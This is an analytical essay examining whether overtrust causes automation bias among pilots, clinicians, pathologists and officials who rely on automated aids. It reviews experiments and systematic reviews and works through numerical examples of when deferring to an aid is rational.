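# Overtrust as a cause of automation bias: the evidence from ergonomics, medicine and law

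## Automation bias and overtrust: what the words mean

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, when other available evidence suggests otherwise. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a computerised checklist identifies it as the one on fire, or a radiologist might miss a tumour because the detection software didn't mark it. Researchers have looked for the effect in aviation, medicine, the military and bail courts. It matters a good deal wherever an organisation or a statute relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes.

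Automation bias is usually explained as the result of people trusting the machine too much. In a footnote to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) write that overtrust and the overreliance that results from it are "widely recognized as a primary cause of automation bias" in ergonomics (the study of how people work with equipment), legal studies and medicine. The footnote cites four works in support, but it also reports a finding that fits the claim less well. In experiments published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following a computer's wrong directive. The same group's earlier work had found a strong link, but in a task where participants could easily see the contradicting information. It is therefore still unclear how much of automation bias comes from overtrust, and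 under what conditions.

### From cockpits to clinics and courts

The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research of the 1990s. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) credit Mosier and colleagues with introducing it to describe the behaviour of pilots in a simulated flight. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, has the term in its subtitle. The behaviour was known earlier. In a 1992 simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

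Most later writers repeat the definition in *Automation bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues: omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Medical researchers applied the idea to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, to electronic prescribing and to pathology, and lawyers applied it to officials who decide cases with a computer's help. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), Kazim and Tomlinson quote an early version of the cockpit definition and note that it is still widely used. But they themselves describe automation bias as a phenomenon in which decision-makers "put too much, or inappropriate, trust in computers" and so give up some of their own judgement.

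Each of these definitions includes a cause. If automation bias is defined as the use of a shortcut, no experiment could show that shortcuts don't cause it, and if it is defined as too much trust, none could show that trust doesn't. A definition that describes only the behaviour (following the system's output, or not acting when it gives none, against available evidence) leaves the cause open to investigation.

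### The errors

A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output. A doctor makes one by accepting an incorrect recommendation from a prescribing system when the patient's record contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In breast screening, a reader makes one by failing to recall a patient for more tests because the software did not mark her cancer. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the designers of such software meant the marks only as alerts. In the screening programme they studied, readers were not supposed to reverse a decision to recall a patient after finding no mark.

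Either error counts as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation when nothing suggests it is wrong has made an ordinary mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues propose that the evidence should be information that a person with the expertise of the role could, with proper effort, have recognised as contradictory. Information that would take unreasonably long to find does not qualify. They call the bias weak when the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when the person attends to it but follows the system anyway.

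Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. A nurse with several patients may check one patient's vital signs too rarely because she expects an alarm to sound. She is complacent even if the alarm never fails, but she commits an omission error only if she misses something. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which earlier writers had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

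### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A judge trusts a risk score if they expect it to help pick out the defendants who will reoffend, even if they have not yet opened a file. Reliance is the act of using the score or following it.

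Lee and See separate trust from behaviour using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See warn that anyone who treats trust as a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and the operator's awareness of the situation.

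People can also rely on tools they don't much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable for predicting behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the pressure comes from the institution. That seems fair, but the court record is the same whether a judge follows a score for self-protection or because they trust it. In mammography, Alberdi and colleagues found that automation bias could coexist with readers' reported mistrust of the software.

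Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Suppose a detection program misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist who expects it to miss one in ten has well-calibrated trust. A colleague who expects it to miss one in a hundred overtrusts it, because her trust is greater than its reliability warrants. Lee and See add that trust should follow changes in a system's capability from one function and one moment to the next, not just match it on average. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer whose scoring system has a good general record, but who knows that its data underrepresent people with gig-economy incomes. If he defers to its high-risk label for such an applicant because of that general record, he overtrusts it in this case, even if that trust is justified in other cases.

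Overreliance means following a system when one should not, whatever the reason. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. The brief is good evidence of overreliance but much weaker evidence of overtrust, because lawyers who were short of time, or who did not realise that such a program could invent a case, might have filed the same document. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves distinguish overreliance, a behaviour, from trust, a psychological state. Yet in the same passage they slip into describing overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, before adding that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload.

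People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is discounting automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an experiment in which Dutch civil servants decided whether to renew the contracts of hypothetical teachers. The civil servants were less likely to follow a numerical prediction of a teacher's performance if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The experimenters connected this with a recent scandal over the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm to flag benefit claimants. The result shows algorithm aversion only if the prediction was better than the civil servants' own judgement, and there is no way to check that when the teachers are hypothetical. It is still a reason not to assume that officials trust algorithms from the start.

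### Inferring overtrust from the error

Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors followed forty wrong recommendations from an automated system last year, and concludes that they overtrust it. If those forty cases are the only evidence of overtrust, then "overtrust" is just another name for the errors and cannot explain them.

Jovchevski and colleagues hold that to find out whether trust is well calibrated, one sets aside other influences on reliance, such as time pressure, and checks whether the decisions were correct. Their example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved 29 of these estimates. The other 38 were negative consultations, in which an expert replaced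 a correct first answer with a wrong one after wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues count these 38, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as cases of overtrust.

Experts who switched to a better answer and experts who switched to a worse one both followed the AI, quite possibly with the same degree of trust. They differed in whether the AI was right about that image, which they did not know. Even perfectly calibrated trust in an imperfect system will lead to some errors. If a tool is right 94 times in 100, and its user has no practical way to identify the six wrong answers, following it every time produces six errors and involves no overtrust.

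The condition about setting other influences aside matters here, because if researchers could exclude every other reason for switching, only trust would remain. The pathology experiment, however, did not control for the experts' confidence in their own estimates, as Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that self-confidence is not part of what calibration means. They are right about the concept, but that does not settle whether trust caused the experts to switch. An expert who is unsure of her own count may defer to an AI even if she rates it no more highly than it deserves.

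Definitions can also skew the result by excluding other causes. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors that result from an unreasonable workload as automation bias. There are good reasons for this when the question is blame, which is largely what interests them. But when the question is what causes the errors, each excluded cause leaves overtrust with a larger share of the rest.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, had already made a similar complaint about complacency. They called it a folk model: an explanation that substitutes one label for another, where it should break a large idea into parts that researchers can measure, and that no result can refute. Their remedy was to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. For overtrust this looks more drastic than necessary. Researchers can ask people how much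 they trust a system, and Alberdi and colleagues report that such ratings have predicted quite well how often people use a tool. (How often people use a tool is, admittedly, a different matter from how often they follow it when it is wrong.)

Asking people how reliable they think an aid is can suggest a very different level of trust than their behaviour does. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of the cockpit programme, describes an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks with a monitoring aid. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always accurate. Six times, the aid gave a directive that those instruments contradicted. On average the students followed 3.92 of the six, and only one student followed none. Their behaviour alone would suggest heavy overtrust, but when Skitka asked how often the aid's directives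 had been correct, their average answer was about 82%, an underestimate of the true figure of 94%.

The instruments were never wrong, so a defender of the overtrust explanation could reply that any weight the students gave the aid's directive was too much, even if they didn't think highly of it. That may be right, but it assumes that the students compared the two sources, and some may never have looked at the instruments.

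### What would show that overtrust is a cause

Overtrust is a cause of automation bias if some of these errors would not have happened had the same people, in the same conditions, trusted the system only as much as it deserved. It is a primary cause if this is true of a large share of the errors. Evidence for either claim has to meet fairly demanding conditions.

Researchers need to measure trust separately from behaviour, and before the error occurs. Skitka gave out the questionnaire only after the last trial, and students who made more commission errors also agreed more strongly that the aid had helped them respond accurately. They may have followed the aid because they thought well of it, or come to think well of it after following it for eight trials. (Skitka's text and table of correlations contradict each other on whether the students who thought the aid most reliable made more or fewer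 errors.) Researchers also need to know the system's true reliability to judge whether trust in it is too high.

Measuring trust beforehand still yields only a correlation, since the people who trust a system most may also be the least experienced or the busiest. The experimenter therefore has to change trust. One might give some clinicians a very favourable account of the system's record and others a more measured one, check that their trust differs, and then see whether their errors differ too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) that partly follows this design. Participants judged from another player's past choices whether that player would cooperate with them, and some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated in the control group and 44% did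 so when the supposed AI advised it. The expert's advice had no significant effect. These participants had already formed a view from the evidence, so a failure to look at it cannot explain the result. The label may well have worked by raising trust, but it could also have made people curious or led them to guess what the experimenters wanted. A separate measure of trust would help to distinguish these explanations.

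Other possible causes must also stay constant, chiefly the use of automated outputs as a shortcut and competing demands on attention. If the group with more trust also has harder cases or less time, we can learn little about the effect of trust from the comparison. Kazim and Tomlinson report that under a heavy mental load people may over-rely on a system even when they have little trust in it, which is hard to reconcile with their description of automation bias as too much trust. Alberdi and colleagues describe how errors can occur without trust. Software that puts many false marks on a mammogram takes up the reader's time, and the reader may then fail to finish searching the image.

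Only experiments can meet all of these conditions, though a student at a simulator, or a doctor who knows that no patient depends on the answer, may not behave as people do at work. Theory helps researchers work out what each proposed cause predicts. Systematic reviews can establish whether a pattern recurs across settings, but if the underlying studies confused trust with reliance, pooling them will not correct the error. Researchers can learn from the records of hospitals, courts and agencies how often people follow or override a system when the consequences are real, but very rarely what those people thought of it. Legal analysis is good evidence of what a human reviewer has to do and of what lawmakers believe about why reviewers fail, but not good evidence that the lawmakers are right. Trials of remedies give more direct evidence about the cause, provided that the researchers measure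 trust as well as errors. The overtrust explanation gains support if a training course lowers excessive trust and errors then fall. But if errors fall while trust stays the same, the course must have worked in some other way, perhaps by getting people to check.

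## Three explanations: too much trust, mental shortcuts and limited attention

Researchers have proposed three explanations of automation bias, which differ on when errors should happen and what would prevent them. Suppose a doctor accepts a prescribing system's recommendation although the patient's record contradicts it. The same wrong prescription could have any of three causes. She may have read the record but trusted the system more. She may have accepted the recommendation to avoid the effort of opening the record. Or she may have meant to open it, but then had to deal with another patient.

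### Too much trust

According to the overtrust explanation, people who hear that a system is good, or find that it is through using it, can come to trust it more than its reliability warrants. When the system then gives a wrong output, they expect it to be right and give it more weight than the evidence against it.

Jovchevski and colleagues support this account with experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002. At the outset, most participants expected an automated aid to do a task much better than a human assistant. Seeing a system make mistakes can reduce trust. But participants trusted the aid more when the experimenters explained why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Knowing the reason for an error may make it easier to excuse.

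*Automated decision aids* suggests how trust might affect the decision itself. The experimenters fitted people's choices and response times to an evidence accumulation model, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. People mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser, but they counted a highly reliable aid's advice directly as evidence. The extent to which they did so correlated with how much they said they trusted the aid. Trust could plausibly lead to error in this way, but giving more weight to a more reliable aid is also sensible, so the result doesn't show that anyone trusted the aid too much.

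If overtrust causes automation bias, errors should rise and fall with the gap between trust and reliability. A more distinctive prediction is that people should still make these errors after examining the contrary evidence. A radiologist who thinks the software can detect things she can't may study a suspicious shadow for some time and still clear the patient because the software didn't mark it. More time or a better view of the shadow won't help much while she holds that belief.

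### The output in place of a search

Mosier and colleagues built the shortcut explanation into their definition of automation bias. According to this explanation, people avoid mental effort where they can, a tendency psychologists describe with the term "cognitive miser". Reading a patient's record or comparing several instruments takes effort. An automated output provides an answer without that effort, and the answer is usually right, so the person accepts it and stops looking.

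Under this explanation, a person might think rather little of the system and still make the error. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-authors argued in 2000 that the bias comes from limits on how people process information, not from any particular belief in the authority of computers. The number of errors should therefore depend on how hard the contrary evidence is to get. Most of them should disappear when people have that evidence in front of them, whatever they believe about computers.

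Skitka tested this prediction in her report to NASA. She wanted to know whether people who follow a wrong directive haven't looked at other information ("short-circuited analysis") or have seen it and discounted it. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told the students what both sources recommended and how reliable each was (50%, 80% or 90%), and they made 18 choices under different combinations of reliability and risk. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that commission errors in her flight simulations probably happened because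 people had not checked the gauges.

That may well be right, but the scenarios are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Skitka made the contrary evidence visible and, at the same time, told the students exactly how far to trust each source. A student who has just read that the computer is right half the time is unlikely to overtrust it, so we would expect the same result if overtrust caused automation bias.

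The averages also hide differences between people. In the airliner scenario, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer, even though they could see all the evidence. If some people overtrust computers and others distrust them, the average can still be zero. Such a split would fit a suggestion from Skitka's group that beliefs about computers matter more when the evidence is easy to see, and effort matters more when the evidence is hard to get.

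In the car and nuclear scenarios, students preferred whichever source recommended doing something, which may be another cause of commission errors. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges showed nothing wrong, the average score was 0.36. When the sources swapped roles, it was −0.38. In the flight simulations, the aid typically recommended an action while the gauges implied that none was necessary, so some of the students who followed the aid may have done so because they preferred acting to doing nothing.

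### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. A person with several tasks can't attend to all of them at once. Automated tasks mostly run without help and manual ones don't, so the person attends to the manual tasks and checks the automation less often or less carefully. When the automation fails, the person is busy with something else. Earlier writers had treated automation bias as a special kind of decision bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it also depends on attentional processes like those behind complacency.

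In their model, complacency and automation bias both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Jovchevski and colleagues list some of the factors the 2010 review identified. Bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. It also tends to be greater when the aid gives users no indication of its confidence in each case. Workload, time limits and accountability also affect bias.

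If limited attention causes the errors, people should make more of them as competing tasks become more demanding and fewer when those tasks are removed. Displaying the contrary evidence more prominently should help only if people have attention to spare for it. A cognitive miser, by contrast, would skip the check even without competing tasks. In practice, it is often hard to tell the two explanations apart. The students in Skitka's flight simulations had to keep a joystick aligned with a moving target throughout every trial, so those who failed to look at the gauges may have been saving effort or may just have been busy.

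Some evidence suggests that competing tasks don't fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found the bias among people with only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. Limited attention could still explain this if people sometimes look at contrary evidence without properly taking it in. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman had raised this possibility for commission errors, and thought there was little evidence on whether people neglected the other information or gave it too little weight. This broader version of the attention explanation is harder to test because a person who looks at a gauge without registering the reading behaves much like one who registers it but trusts the computer more.

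Writers on automation bias also cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 article for the overtrust explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues, for example, quote its description of complacency and automation bias as "conscious or unconscious responses of the human operator induced by overtrust" in the automation. But the article is subtitled "an attentional integration", and its abstract gives attention the "central role" and doesn't mention overtrust.

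The two claims are compatible if trust affects attention. A pilot who trusts the autopilot too much looks at the altimeter less often and so misses a slow loss of height. Overtrust would then be the earlier cause and inattention the later one. But attention can lapse for other reasons. A nurse with six patients will check each monitor less often than a nurse with two, whether or not she trusts the alarms. A more accurate idea of how often the alarms fail should get her checking again if her errors came from overtrust, but it might only make her more anxious if they came from having six patients. The attention model allows for both cases, so it can't by itself support the claim that overtrust is the primary cause.

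### Errors that don't need complacency

Alberdi and colleagues thought that complacency had become too easy an explanation. When an operator misses something the computer also missed, it is natural to assume that the operator left the job to the machine, and to respond with training and warnings. They cite Moray, who objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be faults in the tools, and Wickens and Dixon, who proposed that operators often know an aid is unreliable but depend on it anyway to keep some mental capacity free for their other tasks.

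Alberdi and colleagues drew partly on their own study of breast screening to diagram how software that only gives alerts could lead people to miss more. They proposed that a reader might search the mammogram less thoroughly, or give the software's marks more diagnostic weight than its designers intended. When there is no mark, she might also become stricter about what counts as suspicious.

Overtrust can lead to any of these, but so can the time readers lose to false marks, which usually become more common as software becomes more sensitive. If the software correctly marks a cancer but the mark sits among obviously false ones, a reader may dismiss every mark on the image and miss the cancer. The hospital would record this as a cancer missed with computer support, but it isn't automation bias, because the reader followed the software too little.

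Alberdi and colleagues include trust in the diagram. They describe complacency as the result of a person weighing their trust in the tool against their trust in their own ability. But they add that people sometimes hand over responsibility to a tool they don't trust. The mere presence of a computer may cause this, much as people make less effort when they share a job with others. People may also rely on a tool they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better information. The screening study found evidence of this with cancers that were hard to detect.

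Some of the other errors in the diagram come from what Alberdi and colleagues call normative reliance, meaning reliance consistent with rational decision-making. Readers who learn that unmarked areas seldom contain cancer may reasonably spend less time on them, especially if they have many marks to examine. When the software misses a cancer, they will tend to miss it too. Readers may also raise their threshold for recalling a patient, because the software prompts them to recall women they would otherwise have passed over and a screening programme can only cope with so many recalls. A reader who compensates by being stricter elsewhere will miss some cancers that she would have caught without the software, even if she misses fewer in total.

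### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use what a person looked at to help explain why they made an error. They associate weak bias, in which the person doesn't consult the evidence against the system, with mental shortcuts and complacency, and regard it as a form of negligence. They attribute strong bias, in which the person follows the system despite that evidence, to overtrust. They think strong bias involves epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from.

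They class an experiment on electronic prescribing as an example of weak bias, because the medical students who followed wrong advice had looked at less of the information that could have shown it was wrong. They class the pathology experiment, in which experts dropped their own estimates for the AI's, as an example of strong bias. They also imagine a radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule benign. She notices the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's significant history of smoking. She knows both are warning signs, but still discharges the patient because she regards the software as the better authority.

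The imaginary radiologist is an easy case because we know what she was thinking. In real cases, what a person looked at is only a rough guide to the cause. Someone who never opened the record can't have compared it with the system's advice and preferred the advice. But they may have left it closed because they trusted the system completely and saw no reason to check it. Jovchevski and colleagues write only that overtrust "need not necessarily" involve a failure to look at the evidence, so it sometimes may. Researchers who attribute every case of weak bias to shortcuts will probably underestimate how often overtrust is the cause.

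With strong bias, the likely mistake is to assume that it shows overtrust. A person who sees the contrary evidence and still follows the system may overtrust it, but may also not have taken the evidence in, or may doubt their own reading of it. Strong bias is still hard to explain by shortcuts, because someone who has already checked and reached their own answer saves no search by adopting the system's. A large amount of strong bias would therefore mean that something besides shortcuts is at work. Whether that is overtrust depends on whether these people had a good reason to defer.

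### When following the system is rational

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Jovchevski and colleagues objected that people often have good reason to prefer an AI's answer to their own. The pathologists may have been unsure of their estimates and had good experience of the AI. If so, following it seems rational, and the reviewer saw no reason to call the result a bias.

A simple example shows how far this objection can go. Imagine an official who reviews applications and can either grant or refuse them. Working alone she is right 80% of the time, and an automated aid is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to fail on the applications she gets wrong than on the rest. Out of 100 applications, one would expect:

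| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Official right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Official wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The official and the aid disagree on 26 applications (when both are wrong they agree, since there are only two options). The aid is right on 18 of the 26, or 69%. If the official can't tell which 18 these are, her best policy is to follow the aid every time. She then gets 90 applications right instead of 80, but she also makes eight negative consultations, in which she gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. She does not overtrust the aid, because she believes it is right 90% of the time, and it is.

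Changing her level of trust would make little difference. With two options and independent errors, she will be right most often if she follows the aid whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. An official who thinks the aid is 85% accurate undertrusts it, and one who thinks it is 99% accurate overtrusts it. But if both know that they are right 80% of the time themselves, both will follow it on the same 26 applications and make the same eight errors. Overtrust does not cause the second official's eight errors, because she would have made them with perfectly calibrated trust.

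An official who is going to follow the aid regardless gains nothing by working out her own answer first. If she realised this and stopped reading the applications, she would appear to an observer to show weak bias whenever the aid was wrong.

Common measures of reliance count the eight errors against her. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems, treats 0% as the optimal rate of over-reliance, though it adds that this would require well-calibrated systems and discerning users. When the teams started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. The imaginary official's rate is 10% (8 out of 80), and unless she can tell good advice from bad, she can only reduce it by giving up some of the 18 corrections. The teams' rate rose above 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between two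 systems is usually better evidence than one system's answer, unless they tend to make the same mistakes, so even sensible people would be expected to go wrong in this case.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Under this definition, people who follow a more accurate system in every decision are merely complying with it, even if their results improve. This is a reasonable standard for human review, since an official who always agrees with the aid adds nothing to it. But failing to meet the standard isn't evidence of overtrust. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers instead ask whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. The official meets this second standard, improving from 80% to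 90% with the aid.

Real people don't necessarily defer as much as she does. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared human performance with several rules for combining one's own judgement with an aid's. In three experiments, each with 36 to 40 participants, people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Bartlett and McCarley told them that the aid was right 93% of the time, and gave them feedback after every image. Under one of the rules, "best decides", either the person or the aid makes every decision, whichever is more accurate. This is the official's policy.

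Most participants would have done better with the best-decides strategy. Bartlett and McCarley measured performance by sensitivity, or d′, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting each to a standard normal score. A d′ of 0 is chance, and the aid's was 3. Under best decides, the pair's d′ is the larger of the two individual values. Participants fell short of this by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.24 in the three experiments, although the last difference narrowly missed the threshold for a credible effect. If the two colours came up equally often, their hit and false-alarm rates imply that they were about 84% correct without the aid and 90% with it. Copying the aid would have made them about 93% correct. More deference would therefore have improved their results, although a researcher who counted only the wrong advice they followed would have diagnosed over-reliance.

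Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they can't check in a reasonable time. But they argue that low confidence in oneself isn't enough to make it rational. The loan officer in their example rates his confidence in his own favourable assessment at only two out of four, yet he knows that the system has little data on applicants like this one, which gives him a specific reason to trust it less in this case.

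This seems right, and it identifies what the example of the official leaves out. Unlike the loan officer, she had no way to tell which disagreements the aid would get wrong. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a related position, the total evidence account, which holds that a user should weigh an AI's output with everything else they know rather than defer to it blindly. For the official, weighing all the evidence and deferring blindly lead to the same 100 decisions. The decisions would differ only if she knew something about the particular case.

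People often have some sense of when they are likely to be right. Suppose the official feels sure about half of the applications and gets 95% of those right, and feels unsure about the other half and gets 65% right. Her average is still 80%, and the aid is still right 90% of the time in both halves. When they disagree, the aid is right only 32% of the time if she feels sure, but 83% of the time if she feels unsure. She should therefore keep her own answer when she feels sure and follow the aid when she doesn't. This policy gets 92.5% of the applications right, which is better than she or the aid would do alone, and reduces her negative consultations from eight in 100 applications to about three.

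If she kept following the aid when she felt sure, she would be making an avoidable mistake. Overtrust could explain the mistake if she thought the aid was more than 95% accurate, but so could underestimating how good her own judgement is when she feels sure. An experimenter who doesn't measure people's self-confidence therefore can't tell which negative consultations a well-calibrated person would have avoided.

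Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that one wrong output needn't shake anyone's trust, but that someone who repeatedly drops correct judgements for incorrect outputs, and never trusts the system any less, is at some point failing to respond to the evidence. The official in the original example does this eight times in every 100 applications, and she is right not to trust the aid any less, because it also corrects her 18 times. Bad switches have to be weighed against good ones. By that comparison the pathologists do look worse than the official, since their switches did more harm than good, but this doesn't show whether they switched because of trust.

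The trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues cite is better evidence for their view. Many participants went against their own firm prediction to follow a supposed AI, but not to follow a supposed expert. Anyone who defends this as rational has to show that the participants had reason to think an AI could predict the other player better than they or the expert could. If they relied only on AI's reputation, that reputation led them to trust it too much, which is the first step in the overtrust explanation.

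## What the reviews cited for the overtrust explanation found

One trust game can show that people sometimes follow an AI because of its reputation, but not that overtrust causes most automation bias. To support that broader claim, Jovchevski and colleagues cite four works: a systematic review from medical informatics, a review of experiments on people working with AI, a law article about war crimes, and a short conference paper on explanations of AI advice. Only the two reviews gather evidence about causes. Both link trust to reliance, but their claims about overtrust are more tentative than the claim in the footnote that cites them.

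### Trust in Goddard's 74 studies

The oldest of the four reviews is a 2012 article by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), presents a version of the same review. She searched medical, psychological and engineering databases up to January 2010 and kept 74 studies out of 13,821 papers. About 30 of the studies came from healthcare and 26 from aviation. The rest concerned the military, general computer use and a few other fields. Law was not one of her categories.

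Goddard writes that trust is "possibly the strongest driving factor in overreliance" when it is out of line with the system's reliability. With that condition, the claim isn't very surprising, since one would expect people who trust a system more than it deserves to follow it more than they should. Goddard doesn't estimate how many errors come from such people, or compare the size of trust's effect with that of workload or inexperience. She seems to rank trust first because more studies support it than any other factor, which may only reflect what researchers chose to study.

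The studies Goddard reviewed also rarely stated how accurate the automated system was, and without that figure nobody can tell whether a participant trusted it too much. Most of the studies had other aims and reported errors after wrong advice only in passing. Goddard concludes that writers often postulate automation bias but that it "lacks clear empirical evidence".

Some of the evidence fits the overtrust explanation. In several studies, people monitored an alerting system less well when it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and Goddard attributes this to overtrust. But a sensible person also checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so the pattern alone doesn't show that anyone trusted the system too much.

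Goddard gives almost as much weight to self-confidence. In three experiments where people had several tasks, those more confident in their own decisions relied less on the aid. Dreiseitl found that physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. Lee and Moray argued in 1996 that reliance is essentially a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in oneself. Goddard follows them in suggesting that automation bias and complacency may depend mainly on how well people balance the two.

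This differs slightly from the overtrust explanation. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that a system is right 85% of the time. Working alone, she is right 90% of the time, but she thinks she is right only 70% of the time. When she disagrees with the system, she will defer to it, and if their errors are independent, she will usually be wrong to do so. Her trust in the system is well calibrated, so these errors come from her low opinion of her own judgement, although teaching her to trust the system less might well reduce them.

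After finishing the review, Goddard still listed the idea that higher trust leads to more errors among the hypotheses for her own experiment with doctors.

### The pooled estimate

In her review, Goddard also pooled four healthcare studies (Hillson, Tsai, Sowan and Southern) to estimate how much harm wrong advice does. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with either a wrong computer interpretation or none. In Sowan's study, nurses looked for errors in children's drug infusions, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

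| Study | Wrong decisions with the system | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| Tsai, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) |
| Southern, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) |
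| **Pooled** | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

When the system was wrong, people who used it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who didn't. All four studies point the same way, so the effect is probably real. Its exact size is less certain. Tsai's 360 readings came from only 30 physicians, and if the analysis counted each reading as an independent case, the interval is probably too narrow. Sowan's control group had orders too, only handwritten ones, so that study compares two formats more than it compares advice with no advice. (Goddard's description of Southern's study also gives different counts from her analysis, but the study contributes only a tenth of the weight.)

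Clinicians in the control groups made the wrong decision 42% of the time with no wrong output to mislead them. Among clinicians who were shown wrong output, the rate was 54%, so the system accounts for only about 12 percentage points of it. Roughly four in five of the errors in that second group would probably have happened anyway, and a hospital that counted them all as automation bias would overstate the system's effect.

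We can't infer from the ratio why the system had this effect, because Goddard pooled counts of wrong decisions but no measure of trust. Overtrust, mental shortcuts and limited attention could each raise the ratio above 1.

Goddard considers negative consultations, in which people change a correct answer to a wrong one, the clearest measure of automation bias, since a person who was wrong from the start can't have been misled. In the four studies that reported them, they occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. The rate was lowest in Friedman's 1999 study, where doctors who consulted a diagnostic system gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In Westbrook's 2005 study the rate was 7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. The rate was highest in McKibbon's 2006 study, where physicians answered questions using electronic information resources they had chosen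 themselves, which is closer to looking something up than to following a recommendation.

These rates don't measure trust either. The imaginary official who followed a more accurate aid whenever the two disagreed made negative consultations in 8% of cases, near the middle of Goddard's range, even though she trusted the aid exactly as much as she should have. The studies also had no control group, so some of the doctors might have changed their answers just because they reconsidered the case.

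### Romeo and Conti's 35 studies

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants. The total is a little misleading because 9,000 of them took part in a single study by Horowitz and Kahn, which involved classifying aeroplanes. Romeo and Conti describe the results study by study and don't pool them.

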